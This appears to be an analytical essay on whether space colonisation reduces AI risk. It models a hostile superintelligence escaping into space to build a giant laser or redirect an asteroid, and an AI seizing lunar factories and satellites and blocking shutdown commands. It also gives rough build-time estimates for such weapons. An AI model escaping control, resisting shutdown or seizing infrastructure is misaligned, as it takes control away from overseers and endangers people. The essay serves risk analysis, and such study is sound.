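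τ = ln(K_max/K_min) ÷ α

where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels of technology that we could notice, and α is the rate at which technology grows. If the highest level is a million times the lowest, a civilisation whose technology doubles every five years is detectable for about 100 years. If it doubles every year, the window is only 20 years. On this account the silence is no evidence that AI kills civilisations, so it gives people no special reason to rush to another planet.

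### Defending Earth from space

A different argument for going into space concerns a world where people have already built safe superintelligence, but somebody else has built a hostile one. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum post, argues that the safe AI might lose because it stayed on Earth. The argument has four premises:

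1. Several superintelligences exist, and none of them has enough power to stop the others.
2. The safe ones obey people who do not expand into space.
3. A hostile one escapes into space.
4. It can gather enough resources there to build a weapon that Earth can't resist.

The weapon might be a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. The post generalizes this into a "minimum viable defense theorem", under which defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon an enemy could build from what the defenders have left unused.

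A simple model shows how demanding the rule is. Let *D* be the defenders' share of all resources, and suppose they need *k* units to cancel one unit of the attacker's. They are safe if D is at least k(1 − D), which means

D ≥ k ÷ (1 + k)

If attack and defence are equally efficient, defenders need half of all resources. They need only about 1% if defence is a hundred times more efficient, but 91% if attack is ten times more efficient. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Defenders who stayed on Earth would therefore have too small a share, almost however efficient they were.

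The rule is too strict, however, because it counts everything the attacker could ever gather and assumes nobody interferes until the weapon is ready. The argument's weakest premise is that defenders stay on Earth the whole time the hostile AI is building.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, notes that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while an attacker could take resources on Earth or in space without anyone's consent. A police force or a company, for example, might have no authority to mine asteroids. But governments would presumably change the rules if they could see a hostile AI building a weapon and had time to respond.

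How much time they would have depends on how fast the AI's machinery could multiply. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. Suppose the escaped AI starts with 100 tonnes of machines and tries to double the light falling on Earth, which would in time make the planet uninhabitable. If it turned a third of the sunlight it collected into electricity, and half of that electricity into laser light, it would need collectors with six times the area of Earth's disc. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh about 770 billion tonnes, which would take 33 doublings, or about 33 years, to build.

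An asteroid would take less machinery. To change the speed of a rock 10 km across by one metre per second, the AI could throw about 545 million tonnes of material off it at 2.4 km per second, roughly the speed needed to leave the Moon. The usual machine for this is a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that needs no rocket fuel. In *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*, David describes work by the physicist Gerard O'Neill and his colleagues, who thought a lunar mass driver several kilometres long could launch 600,000 tons a year. At that rate, about 90 of them could throw off enough material in ten years.

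Ten years after that, the asteroid would be at least 300,000 km from where it would otherwise have been, which could turn a near miss into a hit. Few asteroids of that size come near Earth, though, and astronomers would probably notice if one changed course. Defenders with machines in space could push it back with the same effort.

A head start matters more than the choice of weapon. If defenders launched 100,000 tonnes of machinery when the hostile AI had 100 tonnes, and both doubled every year, the defenders would always have 1,000 times as much. They would lose this lead if they waited ten years to launch. Defenders with superintelligent advisers would be unlikely to wait that long while they could see an enemy growing. But if machinery doubled every month, they would lose the lead in ten months, and governments often take longer than that to agree.

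A commenter objected that a giant space laser would be fragile, and that an AI on Earth could wreck it with a projectile that took far less to build. The post's author tended to agree, but replied that an AI farther away could build the same weapon once it had gathered enough resources. But at Pluto's distance, sunlight is 1,600 times weaker than at Earth, so the AI would need 1,600 times as many collectors for the same power, unless it had fusion reactors.

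The argument therefore gives defenders a good reason to put telescopes, interceptors and perhaps mines in space, but not to send settlers. Ivliev points out that machines sent into space can wait for very long periods, and that their makers can accept losing many of them. A settlement of a few thousand people would need constant supplies of air and food and would add almost nothing to the defenders' industry. Its main contribution might be that supplying it would keep rockets and launch sites ready, so defenders would be less likely to be stuck on Earth when they needed to leave.

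### Better institutions

Some people who think a colony would give essentially no protection from a misaligned AI still think it could make a good outcome more likely. Its founders could design laws and incentives from scratch, and the price and hardship of the journey might select unusually able and committed people. The colonists might cooperate on AI safety better than companies on Earth do, or set an example that improved Earth's institutions, as the settlement of North America arguably did for Europe's. If AI developed slowly enough, they might build the first AI able to improve itself, and do it more carefully than anyone else would.

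The American comparison suggests that change would be slow. English settlers founded Jamestown in 1607, and the colonies declared independence 169 years later, with about 2.5 million people. Settlement also brought slavery and destroyed many Native American societies, so a new start does not guarantee better institutions. New Zealand is a better example of a small, remote society adopting a reform early. It had about 700,000 people when it gave women the vote in 1893. But Britain first let some women vote for Parliament 25 years later, and Garrett's date for superintelligence is less than 15 years away.

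A colony might also attract the wrong settlers. A ticket that costs half a million dollars favors people who are wealthy and willing to take risks, and people who like risk are poorly suited to building superintelligence. The best AI researchers would probably prefer to stay near the largest computers. Life support could make politics worse, because whoever ran the air supply would have a power over opponents that no government on Earth has. People who want a carefully chosen community with new rules could found one much sooner on Earth, although outsiders could more easily join and change it.

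A colony could not build the first superintelligence without help from Earth. According to Osmonbekov, even SpaceX's planned lunar factories would use chips shipped from Earth. A few hundred settlers could make a more modest contribution, such as working out good rules for switching off an AI that runs essential equipment. Engineers on Earth might copy these rules, but they could also develop them in their own power stations and submarines.

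### More people who could build AI

New societies could also build dangerous AI that governments on Earth would have prevented. People disagree about how much an extra settlement would add to this risk. One view is that the risk depends on how many people work on AI, not on how many places they work in. On this view, a colony of a million people would add little risk, since it would increase the human population by only about 0.01%.

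The opposing view is that a single planet can coordinate more easily. Its governments can agree to slow AI development and police the agreement. Settlements months of travel apart, with no common police force, might race to deploy their own AI because each fears that another will deploy an unsafe one first.

The second view is more convincing if the colony can build superintelligence. Suppose five organisations on Earth can do so, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Adding the colony as a sixth builder with the same 2% chance raises the total to 11.4%, even if few people live there.

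An early colony would have too little power to be that sixth builder. A thousand colonists using 10 kW each would need 10 MW, most of it to stay alive. Even the full 10 MW would run the computers on only about 83 of SpaceX's satellites. Ivliev reports that SpaceX aims to be launching a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027, which would take about 8,300 satellites.

But a small colony could matter as a legal haven. Many of the world's merchant ships fly the flags of Panama or Liberia, whose rules and taxes suit the owners. An independent colony with only a few officials could register the satellites of AI companies that wanted to avoid restrictions on Earth. Governments could respond by barring those companies from buying chips or launching satellites, as long as chips and rockets came from Earth.

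Colonists would also want highly independent AI, because they would be short of workers. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk expects robots to do most of the work in the lunar factories, and that his predictions about timing are often too optimistic. People on Earth could supervise robots on the Moon, but the signal delay rules this out on Mars, so settlers there would want AI that could run a factory for months with little oversight. Such AI is harder to control. But companies and armies on Earth already want it and can pay far more for it, so a small colony would do little to speed up its development.

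### Factories and launchers for an AI to seize

Industry in space could give a misaligned AI a much better start. SpaceX wants to make AI satellites from local materials in factories on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver. NASA has chosen eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon. SpaceX also plans to ask US regulators for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites, according to Ivliev. At 120 kW each, the computers on a million satellites would use 120 GW. He warns that these are commercial ambitions and that nobody has shown they will work.

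If they did work, an AI that seized 100,000 tonnes of lunar machinery instead of starting with 100 tonnes of its own would save ten doublings. At one doubling a year, that is ten years, enough to erase the defenders' entire lead in the earlier example. The AI would also be hard to switch off. People can cut the power to a data centre on Earth, but a satellite makes its own electricity, so they would have to send a shutdown command, which the AI might block, or destroy the satellites one by one.

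The mass driver would be less useful as a weapon against Earth. If a year's output of 600,000 tons hit Earth at 11 km per second, it would carry the energy of eight or nine megatonnes of TNT, somewhat less than the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Small pieces would burn up in the atmosphere. An AI would gain more by using the mass driver to send machines to the asteroids.

Some people see a benefit in moving AI into space, because it would separate AI from the only planet where humans can live outdoors. An AI might also find it easier to leave than to fight for Earth. Moving it there might work if the AI wanted only to be left alone. Any other misaligned AI would gain access to nearly all of the Sun's energy, while people kept less than a billionth.

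Robots could build all of this without a colony, so a small settlement would add little to the danger. A larger one would add more once it began making its own chips, which it would have to do to be fully self-supporting. While chips come only from Earth, people on Earth can limit the growth of a factory captured by an AI by stopping shipments, although an AI that also held a million satellites could reuse their chips. An AI that captured a colony's chip factory would no longer need anything from Earth.
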